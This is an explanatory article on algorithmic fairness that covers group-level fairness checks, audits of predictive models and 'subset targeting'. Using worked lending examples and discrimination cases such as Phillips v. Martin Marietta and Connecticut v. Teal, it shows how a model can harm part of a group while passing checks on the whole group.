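# Subset Targeting: Discrimination Hidden Inside a Group, and the Multiaccuracy Audits Meant to Prevent It

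## Predictors, group fairness measures and audits

Subset targeting is discrimination against part of a group by a predictive model that looks fair and accurate on the group as a whole. Such models estimate the probability of an event, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a defendant committing another crime. Lenders and courts act on these estimates, so people can lose loans or their freedom because of a skewed model. The usual tests for discrimination compare averages over a few large groups, such as men and women, and a group's average can look fine even when the model treats some of its members badly.

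### Scores, labels and errors

A bank deciding on mortgage applications can't know who will repay, even with a thick file on each applicant. At best, it can estimate the probability that each one will. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) compares the bank to a weather forecaster, who can likewise give only a probability of rain on a particular day a year from now.

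The bank uses a *predictor*, a function f that takes what the bank knows about an applicant x and returns a *score* f(x) between 0 and 1. The bank reads the score as the probability that x repays. The *label* y(x) is 1 if the applicant later repays and 0 if not. The *residual* is the difference f(x) − y(x).

The bank can learn almost nothing from a single residual, because it observes only whether an applicant repaid (1) or defaulted (0), not the true probability of repayment. An applicant with a score of 0.9 who defaults has a residual of +0.9, but one in ten such applicants should default if the score is right. Averages are more useful. If the bank gives 1,000 people a score of 0.9 and 700 of them repay, the average residual is +0.2, and the bank has overrated them. A negative average means the bank has underrated them, which in lending is the error that leads to applicants being denied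 loans.

The label takes more judgment than a 0 or a 1 suggests. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked with about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, and there "default" meant falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the next 18 to 24 months. Someone who missed a phone bill and someone who walked away from a mortgage could end up with the same label. A bank also never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it has no labels of its own for the very applicants it may have wronged. (A label that covers all of a person's accounts, with any lender, gets round some of this.)

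The bank turns a score into a decision by picking a *decision threshold* t and lending when f(x) > t. The right t depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for loans at the best rates. In the data that Hardt and colleagues used, 82% of people at that cut-off did not default on anything. If a lender breaks even on people at the cut-off, lending to a defaulter costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

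Those two mistakes give the two error rates. Write d = 1 for a loan and d = 0 for a refusal:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters who get a loan, Pr(d = 1 | y = 0).
- The *false negative rate* is the share of repayers whom the bank refuses, Pr(d = 0 | y = 1).

Raising t lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, though either may stay the same. "Positive" here means "repays", but this is a convention. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that people who build default models often count default as the positive outcome, which swaps the two error rates and causes a lot of confusion.

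### Four group-level checks

A *group-level check* compares averages over a few large groups named in advance. Psychologists who studied educational tests had developed similar checks by the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them. There are dozens of variants, but the four below cover most of what auditors compute. In each, a and b are the two groups.

*Statistical parity* (also "demographic parity") asks whether the bank approves both groups at the same rate:

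Pr(d = 1 | a) = Pr(d = 1 | b)

Demographic parity is the easiest check to run because it ignores the label, but that is also its flaw. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank could pass by lending to qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. If the groups repay at different rates, a bank that foresaw every default and lent only to those who would repay would fail.

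*Equalized odds*, the measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares like with like. Among people who would repay, both groups should have the same chance of a loan, and likewise among people who would default:

Pr(d = 1 | y, a) = Pr(d = 1 | y, b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

In other words, both error rates match across groups. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires this only among people who would repay. On the 2003 credit data, a single cut-off for everybody fails even the weaker version, because among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

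*Equal accuracy* asks whether the bank's decisions turn out right equally often in each group:

Pr(d = y | a) = Pr(d = y | b)

Berk and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that few people use equal accuracy across groups as a fairness measure, because it lumps both kinds of mistake together. Suppose the bank makes ten mistakes per hundred applicants in each group. In one group, all ten are refusals of people who would have repaid, while in the other, all ten are loans to people who default. Accuracy is 90% in both, but only the first group has members who were wrongly refused.

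*Calibration within groups* looks at the scores rather than the decisions. Of the people in a group who get a score of v, a share v should repay:

Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v, a) = v, for every score v, and the same for b

If this holds, a score of 0.8 means the same thing for everyone, and the bank has no reason to interpret it differently for different groups. Calibration also takes little effort to achieve. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model on US census data to predict income, with no fairness adjustment, and it was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This works when the model can tell, directly or from other features, which group a person belongs to. Passing a calibration test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model was built with care.

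### Why the checks conflict

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose label is 1, here the share who repay. When base rates differ, calibration and equal error rates generally can't both hold. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate p. So if repayers average s₁ and defaulters average s₀, then p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p. Unless the model is never wrong (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0), only one value of p solves this equation for given s₁ and s₀, so groups with different base rates can't share both averages.

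That is the core of a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It concerns average scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a matching result for yes-or-no decisions, using the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that turn out right:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

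FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same FNR but different prevalence p, their FPRs must differ.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend (so "positive" now means the bad outcome). The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they were arguing over, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If both groups have, for illustration, a PPV of 0.65 and a false negative rate of 0.35, the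 formula gives false positive rates of 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

People disagree about whether calibration or equal error rates matter more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favour calibration, and give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B on each of ten days. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are calibrated, but the predicted chance of rain on sunny days was much higher in A than in B, and the mayor of A can complain about lost tourists. Nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance, so the unequal errors are no sign of bias. Barocas and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that errors that keep falling on a group that is already badly off are a harm even when the forecaster did its best, and that publishing the error rates gives the model's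 owner a reason to collect better data. Both points seem right, and which check to run depends on what the score is for.

### What an audit is and what it needs

An audit tests an existing system against a stated standard. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. The company that built the system conducts a first-party audit internally, a contractor it hires conducts a second-party audit, and an organisation that has no contract with the company conducts a third-party audit. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, however useful they are to the company.

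More independent auditors usually have less access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three main levels of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access also reveals some of the system's inner workings, and white-box access reveals all of them, including the model's parameters. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, internal teams typically have white-box access, regulators have something between white-box and grey-box, hired or trusted outside auditors have grey-box, and academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users have only black-box.

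Black-box access is very useful for group-level checks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum that an audit should have, and notes that AI systems are better suited to this kind of testing than human decision-makers because an auditor can ask a model the same question thousands of times. This assumes that the auditor queries the same model that real applicants face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much more access would help. They trained 1,650 small models with known gaps between two groups, then had a second neural network estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. When this second network was reasonably large, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so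 the outputs contain all the information the auditor needs, and the main limit is how many of them the auditor sees. This explanation should also hold for larger models, although the study used tiny models and artificial data.

Besides access, the auditor needs a sample of people who resemble the bank's real applicants. All four checks also require each person's group membership, which the bank may not have on file. For the 2003 credit data, the race records came from the US Social Security Administration. Beyond group membership, statistical parity requires only the decisions. Equalized odds and equal accuracy require a *labelled sample*, meaning people whose outcomes the auditor already knows, and calibration requires both labels and scores.

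No real model has a gap of exactly zero, so an audit needs a *tolerance*, α, the largest violation that still passes. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives the example of a regulator who caps the difference in approval rates between two groups of credit applicants. The auditor queries the model one profile at a time, and stops once the evidence for a pass or a fail is strong enough or the query budget runs out. Models with a gap near the tolerance often got no verdict. Sampling error explains much of this. With 50 people in each group and approval rates around one half, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and bringing that down to one point takes 5,000 people in each group. Auditing for equal opportunity took even more data, because the auditor can only use people whose label is 1.

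Passing a group fairness check does not prove that a predictor is fair, and Hardt and colleagues openly acknowledge this about their own measure. They describe two hypothetical worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses the applicant's group directly. In the other, it uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and alone determines who repays. Most people would judge the two scores very differently, but scores, groups and labels follow the same statistical pattern in both worlds, so no check based only on those three can distinguish them.

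### Auditing a model versus training a fair one

An audit takes the predictor f as fixed. The auditor measures f and reports the results, without needing to know how the bank built it. Making a fair predictor is a separate job, with drawbacks that an audit doesn't have. The bank can alter the data before training, add a fairness constraint to the training itself, or adjust the model's outputs after training.

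Hardt and colleagues took the last route with the credit scores, choosing thresholds that met each standard at the least cost to the lender. A single threshold for everybody kept 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. Equalized odds costs so much because the lender has to classify every group as badly as the one that the scores predict worst. The adjustment needs only each person's score and group, plus overall statistics on how scores relate to labels in each group, so a bank can repair a model this way without retraining it.

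## What subset targeting is, and how it differs from other discrimination

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues introduced the term "subset targeting" in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They gave three examples of a company that satisfies statistical parity between a protected group S and everyone else, yet treats people in a plainly unfair way. The last, subset targeting, works because parity for S doesn't imply parity for subsets of S. They pointed out that a malicious company can exploit this in many ways.

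### An advertisement and a refusal

In their example, an advertiser shows an ad to members of S who are likely to want the product and to people outside S who are very unlikely to want it. Suppose S has 1,000 members, another 9,000 people are outside it, and one in ten of each group sees the ad, so parity holds. If half of the 100 viewers in S click on the ad, but only 1% of the 900 viewers outside S do, then S accounts for about 85% of the clicks despite being a tenth of the population. If the ad is for an expensive loan, the advertiser can steer a minority towards bad credit while its exposure figures look even.

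Dwork and colleagues also give an example about HIV. Statistical parity has the useful side effect of hiding who belongs to a group. If HIV-positive and HIV-negative people see an ad equally often, nobody can infer a person's HIV status from the fact that they saw it. But this protection is "not hereditary", meaning it doesn't extend to subsets. An advertiser who mainly wants to reach people with AIDS can show the ad to all of them and still keep the two groups' overall rates equal by skipping HIV-positive people who don't have AIDS.

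A company can use the same trick to exclude people. Take 1,000 HIV-positive people, of whom 100 have AIDS, and 99,000 HIV-negative people. The company puts all 100 people with AIDS into a category B, together with 9,900 of the HIV-negative people. A tenth of each group is now in B, so parity holds for HIV status. The company then refuses to do business with anyone in B. Dwork and colleagues say that this costs it only a small amount of HIV-negative business. Whether the loss is small depends on what share of HIV-positive people have AIDS, because the company has to turn away the same share of HIV-negative customers, though it can choose those who would have spent the least.

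### A definition in four parts

Dwork and colleagues gave examples rather than a formal definition, but the examples have the same four parts. A predictor or decision rule targets a subset when there is:

- *a group* S, whose average treatment somebody checks;
- *a subset* T of S, which one can pick out using facts known before the outcome;
- *a harm* to T, meaning that its treatment misses a stated standard by more than the tolerance α;
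- *acceptable figures* for S, meaning that S as a whole is within α on the measure that the check uses.

For a bank that underrates part of a group, the last two parts are:

E[f(x) − y(x) | x in T] < −α, while |E[f(x) − y(x) | x in S]| ≤ α

E stands for the average. Both can be true if the bank overrates the rest of S, or if T is too small a part of S to move the group's average much.

What counts as harm depends on the standard. In the advertising example, the advertiser's guesses about who wants the product may be exactly right. Its residuals would then average zero on every relevant subset, and the only harm would be that interested members of S see the ad much more often than interested people elsewhere. The company that refuses people with AIDS may not be predicting anything. A definition based on residuals is therefore narrower than what Dwork and colleagues had in mind, because it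 covers only harms that come from wrong scores. Wrong scores still cause a lot of harm in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where people act on them.

### Redlining, tokens and gerrymanders

The appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness* is a "catalog of evils", a list of discriminatory practices that Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent. Most are easy to tell apart from subset targeting because they show up in the figures for the whole group. The crudest is to test for membership in S and give members a worse outcome. *Redundant encoding* replaces that test with a practically equivalent one. For example, a website that deletes the field for a man's sexual orientation can often infer it from his friends' orientations, as was done in an informal study of Facebook users that the paper cites. Both practices give members of S less of whatever is on offer, and comparing approval rates reveals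 this.

*Redlining* is a form of redundant encoding in which a lender refuses to lend in a neighbourhood because its residents are poor or belong to a racial minority. If many of a city's black applicants live there, the lender's approval rate for black applicants falls, and the group-level check detects it. But the lender can raise the rate again by approving more black applicants from richer districts. Redlining then becomes subset targeting, because the lender passes the check while residents of the redlined neighbourhood still can't get a loan.

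The *self-fulfilling prophecy* is closer to subset targeting. A firm deliberately hires unqualified members of S so that it can later cite their poor record as a reason not to hire more. It hires from S at an acceptable rate, but the qualified members it passes over lose out. This fits the definition if the check is statistical parity, but not if it is equal opportunity, because the firm rejects qualified members of S more often than qualified outsiders and so fails that check for S as a whole. A milder version apparently happens in job interviews. Dwork and colleagues, crediting the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, describe firms that take care to interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit, but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

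*Reverse tokenism* is a different kind of cover-up. A bank turns down one excellent applicant from outside S so that, if a member of S complains, it can point to someone better qualified who was also rejected. This is not subset targeting, because the applicant used as cover is outside S and one person is too few for an audit to measure.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the closest relative of all. They imagine a population split evenly by race and by gender, with the two independent of each other, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. Its approval rates are:

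| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier rejects every black woman and every white man, and approves every black man and every white woman. If the four groups are the same size, an auditor who compares men with women, or black people with white people, finds no gap in approval rates. If half of each group deserves approval, the false positive and false negative rates are also 50% for each race and each gender, so the classifier passes equalized odds as well. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

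Fairness gerrymandering is a kind of subset targeting, since black women are a subset of both women and black people, and the figures for both larger groups are acceptable. Kearns and colleagues define their subgroups by combining *protected attributes*, which are traits such as race and sex that a society has decided to protect. Subset targeting is broader, because T can depend on any information the model has about a person, including an illness, a postcode or a shopping habit.

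### Whether it has to be deliberate

The word "targeting" suggests intent, and there is a case for reserving it for deliberate discrimination, because using it more broadly puts careless firms in the same class as malicious ones. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, sets out six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. One is that the decision-maker is prejudiced and regards some people as inferior. A bank that underrates young widows because it has hardly any records of them has formed no such view.

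On the other side, an applicant who can't get a loan is equally badly off whether or not the bank meant to discriminate. An auditor with black-box access can see a model's scores but not its maker's motives. A rule that required proof of intent would also reward banks for never looking at their own errors. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, therefore make no assumptions about how a company trained its model. They consider both a model that learned from too few examples of a minority and one that somebody designed to give wrong answers about some protected people while passing the usual fairness tests. They list subset targeting among the harms that their audit protects against.

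Accidents of this kind do seem to happen. Kearns and colleagues found violations similar to their gerrymandering example when they applied standard training methods to real data. One of the three examples from Dwork and colleagues is also an accident. In the culture of S, the most talented students go into science and the less talented into finance, while everywhere else the reverse is true. An employer unaware of this recruits from finance, hires the right number of people from S, and misses its most talented members.

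The argument against requiring intent is stronger, at least for an audit. Intent matters for blame and affects how hard the audit is. Someone who knows which groups an auditor will check can pick a subset the checks miss, whereas an accidental failure occurs wherever the data happened to be sparse.

### Whether the subset has to be protected

Does T itself have to be a group of special concern? *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who always rejects left-handed applicants. This is arbitrary and stupid, but it differs from rejecting women because left-handed people don't face the same barrier in housing, education and every other job. If they did, handedness would deserve the same concern. If every subset had the same claim as a protected group, any odd pattern in a model's errors would count as discrimination, which would weaken the term.

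If T must be protected, an employer can escape by adding a condition. *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971) was about such a condition. In 1966, Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, though it employed men who had them. Women made up 70–75% of the applicants for the job she wanted, assembly trainee, and 75–80% of the people hired. At the midpoints of these ranges, a woman who applied was about 1.3 times as likely to get the job as a man. The trial court concluded that there was no question of bias against women as such, and the appeals court agreed. The U.S. government's *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae* quotes the appeals court's holding that the company had not discriminated against women as a whole and had only applied a "two-pronged qualification" of being a woman and having small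 children.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, did not allow one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers. But the justices sent the case back to the lower courts instead of ruling outright for Phillips, because the company might still be able to show that family obligations interfered with the job more for women than for men. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but objected to leaving the company that defense, which he thought would allow the stereotypes that Congress had meant to ban. In his view, an employer could hold all its staff to minimum performance standards and require both mothers and fathers to arrange childcare, but its criteria had to be the same for both sexes.

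*Phillips* fits all four parts of the definition. The protected group was women, the subset was mothers of young children, the company flatly refused to hire that subset, and its hiring figures for women overall were excellent. Mothers of young children did not have to be a protected group themselves. It was enough to compare them with fathers of young children, whom the company did not refuse. Had it refused all parents of young children, its rule would have singled out parents, though it might still have harmed women more.

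Kim and colleagues go further and drop the protected group. One version of their audit checks every subset that an auditor can describe with four features, for example race, gender and two others that nobody considers sensitive. These subsets can overlap, and some lie outside any traditionally protected group. This approach suits an audit because the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance whose mistreatment will matter. It is too broad as an account of discrimination, though, because it also covers the left-handed applicants. A sensible middle position requires S to be a group worth protecting but allows T to be any part of it.

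### Whether good overall figures are a defence

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is a harder case than Martin Marietta because the rule looked neutral, whereas Martin Marietta's named the people it excluded. Four black employees of a Connecticut state agency had served as provisional supervisors for almost two years and had to pass a written test to keep the post. They failed and sued. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state promoted some of those who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme.

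| Candidates | Took the test | Passed | Got promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48 | 26 (54.2%) | 11 (22.9%) |
| White | 259 | 206 (79.5%) | 35 (13.5%) |

The pass rate for black candidates was 68% of the rate for white candidates. Federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of an adverse effect. But black candidates were promoted at about 1.7 times the white rate, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

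Five of the nine justices rejected the argument. They reasoned that Title VII protects "any individual", so an employer can't make up for discriminating against some black employees by treating others well. They also thought the state was confusing discrimination with the intent to discriminate. Good overall results might help an employer show that it didn't intend to discriminate, but the four employees hadn't alleged intent. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills that supervisors needed.

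Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority was being inconsistent. The employees had no direct evidence that anyone had discriminated against them and had built their case on group figures from the first stage of the process, so the state ought to be able to answer with group figures from the last. He also expected employers to respond by dropping tests or adopting quotas. Under the majority's rule, he noted, an employer could fold the test score into one overall decision, promote far fewer black candidates than Connecticut did, and face no claim as long as the final rates matched.

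Most predictive models fall within Powell's loophole. A credit model combines all its inputs into one score, so there is no intermediate pass rate to compare. If the model harms part of a group, an auditor has to look at subsets to find the harm.

*Teal* is an imperfect example of subset targeting. The harmed subset would be the 22 black candidates who failed the test, but only their test results distinguish them from the other black candidates, and any test disadvantages the people who fail it. In this case, 53 white candidates failed too. The employees had a case because black candidates as a whole passed at a lower rate than white candidates at that stage. The ruling is relevant to subset targeting because of its principle that gains for some members of a group don't cancel the losses of others.

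The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied that principle to a subset of older workers in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). American law on age discrimination protects workers who are 40 or older. In March 2009, Pittsburgh Glass Works laid off about a hundred salaried employees, and several who were over 50 sued, claiming that the layoffs had disproportionately affected people their age. The trial court rejected the claim, partly because the claim compared people over 50 with everyone younger, including protected workers in their forties. The Third Circuit reversed, reasoning that if a policy favours workers in their forties, adding them to the over-50s "washes out" the evidence of a disparity. The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had ruled the other way, according to the National Law Review.

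### Why not every subset can count

A second dispute in *Karlo* was over the employees' statistician, who had not used a standard procedure for reducing the chance of a false positive. The Third Circuit told the lower court to consider whether the analysis was sound without it. Such procedures matter when someone tests many subgroups, because each added test makes it more likely that at least one subgroup will show a disparity by chance. With 20 unrelated subgroups and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The chance is lower when subgroups overlap, as "over 50" and "over 55" do, but the problem remains.

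An audit for subset targeting doesn't work if the auditor can choose the subset after seeing the outcomes. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any model that makes mistakes could then be called unfair to the people it misclassified. For example, if a bank refuses loans to some people who would have repaid them, the false negative rate among those people is 100%, whatever model the bank uses. Every model that makes this mistake would therefore violate a rule that protected all subsets.

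The same thing happens with scores, even perfect ones. Suppose a bank correctly gives 1,000 people a 0.9 chance of repaying, and 900 of them repay. The average residual is zero, but it is −0.1 for the 900 who repaid and +0.9 for the 100 who defaulted, so the bank has "underrated" the first subset and "overrated" the second. It could avoid this only by giving every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a 0. Kim and colleagues note that passing every possible test in their own audit would mean learning everybody's label exactly, which is impossible from a small sample. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) similarly concludes that some subpopulation will always lack parity, so anyone who demands parity has to limit which subpopulations count.

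This is why the definition requires that T be identifiable from facts known before the outcome. "Women with pre-school-age children" meets this requirement because Martin Marietta knew who they were when they applied. "Applicants whom the bank wrongly refused" does not, because identifying them requires knowing the outcome.

That requirement isn't enough. With enough facts about each applicant, one can write a description that happens to fit exactly the people the model got wrong: the 43-year-old dentist in Leeds, the 29-year-old roofer in Hull, and so on. The description uses only prior facts, but it would be useless on the next batch of applicants. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection to Zhang and Neill's earlier method, which was meant to audit all possible subgroups.

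Their own answer is to check only a fixed, structured class of subgroups. The class needs a bounded *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of people that its subgroups can split in every possible way. If the class can split the auditor's whole sample in every possible way, one of its subgroups will match the misclassified people perfectly, whatever the model did. If the VC dimension is small compared with the sample, such a coincidence is unlikely, and a subgroup that looks badly treated in the sample is probably badly treated outside it too.

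A class can be large and still meet this condition. Kearns and colleagues use the example of Facebook's hate-speech policy, which at the time protected any group defined by combining traits from a list of eight, including race, sex, national origin and religious affiliation. "Black women", for example, counted as a group of their own. By their count, d traits give 2^d groups, so eight give 256. The number of people an auditor needs to estimate all the averages to within ε grows only in proportion to d/ε², so going from eight traits to sixteen raises the number of groups to 65,536 but only doubles the data needed. But if a group makes up 1% of the population, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many people in total to measure that group's own average as precisely as the population's. Audits therefore also set a minimum *mass* γ, the share of the population that a subset must make up.

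Because of these limits, the auditor won't find the victims if no subgroup in the class comes close to matching them. A company that knows which class the auditor uses can choose victims the audit will miss.

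## How a predictor can fail one subset and pass group-level checks

A group's error rate measures how often a predictor makes mistakes in that group but doesn't show which members they affect. If a bank refuses loans to 10% of the people in a group who would have repaid, the rate is the same whether those refused live all over a city or on a few streets. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, all of a group's errors are in one district.

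### Version A: every score in one district is wrong

A bank has 10,000 loan applicants. Of these, 2,000 belong to a protected group S, and 200 members of S live in one district and form the subset R. Half of every group would repay, so there are 1,000 repayers in S and 100 in R. The bank gives each applicant a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and lends to everyone who scores 0.9.

Outside S, the bank randomly gives the wrong score to 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. It therefore refuses 400 people who would have repaid and lends to 400 who will default. Inside S, it gives the wrong score to all 200 people in R and the right score to the other 1,800, so R's repayers get 0.1 and its defaulters get 0.9.

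| Version A | Outside S | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Share repaying, score 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Share repaying, score 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The columns for S and for everyone else are identical, so the bank passes statistical parity, equalized odds, equal accuracy and calibration within groups, with a gap of zero on each. But in R, the bank rejects everyone who would repay and lends only to people who default.

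An auditor who suspected the district could still miss the problem. R's approval rate is 50%, like everyone else's. Its average score of 0.5 matches the share of its residents who repay, so its average residual is zero. The −0.9 for each repayer cancels the +0.9 for each defaulter. The auditor can find the harm only by also sorting R's residents by score. The 100 residents with a score of 0.1 all repay, and their average residual is −0.9. Anyone who can see scores and addresses can identify them before the outcome is known, so version A fits the definition of subset targeting.

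Checking combinations of protected attributes would catch fairness gerrymandering, though *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers have studied settings with many groups considerably less than comparisons of two. These checks wouldn't catch version A, because a district isn't a protected attribute. In the audits that Kearns and colleagues model, the auditor sees each person's protected attributes, label and decision, but may not know what other data the company has, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring firm has bought. The auditor could therefore compare every combination of race, sex and religion without seeing anyone's address.

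The bank could also produce the same figures for S, with 100 repayers refused and 100 defaulters approved, by refusing everyone in R and lending to 100 defaulters elsewhere in S. This disguised redlining, described earlier, is easier to detect than version A because R's approval rate drops to zero and its average residual to −0.4.

### How much room there is to hide

S has 2,000 people and the error rate everywhere else is 10%, so the bank can make 200 mistakes in S without S standing out. In version A, it makes none in S outside R, so it can make all 200 in R.

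The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let e be the lowest error rate the bank could achieve, e′ the error rate it reports for every group, and s the mass of S. Suppose the bank misclassifies everyone in a subset of mass m and does as well as it can on the rest of S. The errors in S then have a total mass of m + (s − m)e. For S to look like everyone else, this must equal s·e′, so

m = s(e′ − e)/(1 − e)

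In version A, e is 0, e′ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, which gives m = 0.02, or 200 of the 10,000 applicants. But no real bank predicts repayment perfectly. If the best achievable error is 5%, m falls to 0.2 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0105, which is 105 applicants.

The formula assumes that the bank gets everyone in the subset wrong. If its predictions there are instead no better than a coin toss, the denominator becomes ½ − e, and the subset can grow to 400 people when e is 0 and about 222 when e is 0.05. The formula also counts all errors together, but to pass equalized odds, the bank has to divide its mistakes in S between repayers and defaulters in the same proportions as it does elsewhere. This is easy in R because half of its residents repay.

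When e′ = e, m is zero, so a bank that predicts as accurately as it can outside S cannot hide its mistreatment of people in S. To hide it, the bank has to predict less accurately outside S than it could, which reduces its profit. Suppose it breaks even on applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying, which means that a default costs it 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. With perfect prediction outside S, it would earn the profit on 4,000 good loans. At a 10% error rate, it makes 3,600 good loans and 400 bad ones, which together earn as much as 3,000 good loans. It gives up a quarter of its possible profit outside S to mistreat 200 people inside it. If the best achievable error rate is 5%, it gives up about 14%.

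That should deter a bank that cares mainly about money, with two exceptions. First, the audit may tolerate some difference in error rates. If S's error rate may exceed everyone else's by two percentage points, a bank with e = e′ = 0.05 can misclassify all of 42 people in S without reducing its accuracy elsewhere. Second, many models are already less accurate than they could be. A bank whose model has a 10% error rate when 5% was possible has already given up the accuracy needed to hide a subset, whether or not it meant to hide one. An auditor rarely knows e, but can train a rival model on the same data. If the rival is clearly more accurate, the bank has room to hide a subset, though this doesn't show that it has hidden one.

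### Version B: everyone in the district gets the same score

A bank can harm R even if it gets R's average repayment rate right and knows nothing about individual residents. In version B, it gives all 200 people in R a score of 0.5, which is R's actual repayment rate. It treats the other 1,800 members of S like everybody else, scoring 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters wrongly. It lends only to people with scores above 0.6, so it refuses everyone in R, including the 100 who would have repaid.

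| Version B | Outside S | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| Share repaying, score 0.9 | 90% | 90% | no such scores |
| Share repaying, score 0.5 | no such scores | 50% | 50% |
| Share repaying, score 0.1 | 10% | 10% | no such scores |

The scores are calibrated for S and for R. The other three checks now show gaps: five points in approval rates, nine in false negative rates, one in false positive rates and four in accuracy. With a tolerance of zero, the bank fails all three. With a tolerance of five points, it fails only equalized odds, because of the nine-point gap in false negative rates. With a tolerance of ten points, it passes everything. S's approval rate is also 90% of the rate for other applicants, above the 80% threshold in US federal guidelines.

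The gap is also harder to detect in a small sample. A random sample of 500 applicants would contain about 50 repayers from S, and the auditor's estimate of the false negative gap would have a standard error of about six points, so a true gap of nine points would often look like noise. An auditor who compared average scores instead of decisions would see an even smaller gap, because repayers average 0.82 outside S and 0.79 inside it.

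A bank that predicts the rest of S well enough can close these gaps completely. Suppose it gives a score of 0.9 to all 900 repayers in S outside R and to 100 of the defaulters there, and 0 to the other 800 defaulters. S then has a 50% approval rate, 10% for both error rates, and 90% accuracy, the same as everyone else, and its scores are still calibrated. Everyone in R still gets 0.5, and none of them gets a loan.

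R is a small case of a weakness that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe for whole groups. A predictor that gives every member of S the average probability for S is perfectly calibrated on S, but it disadvantages the qualified members. In their mortgage example, the members of S are, on average, poor and unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm designed to maximise the lender's returns might therefore learn to distinguish among other applicants but give everyone in S the same low score. Their other example is a genomics company that estimates the risk of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. The company shouldn't lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's, but it should consider more than their ancestry.

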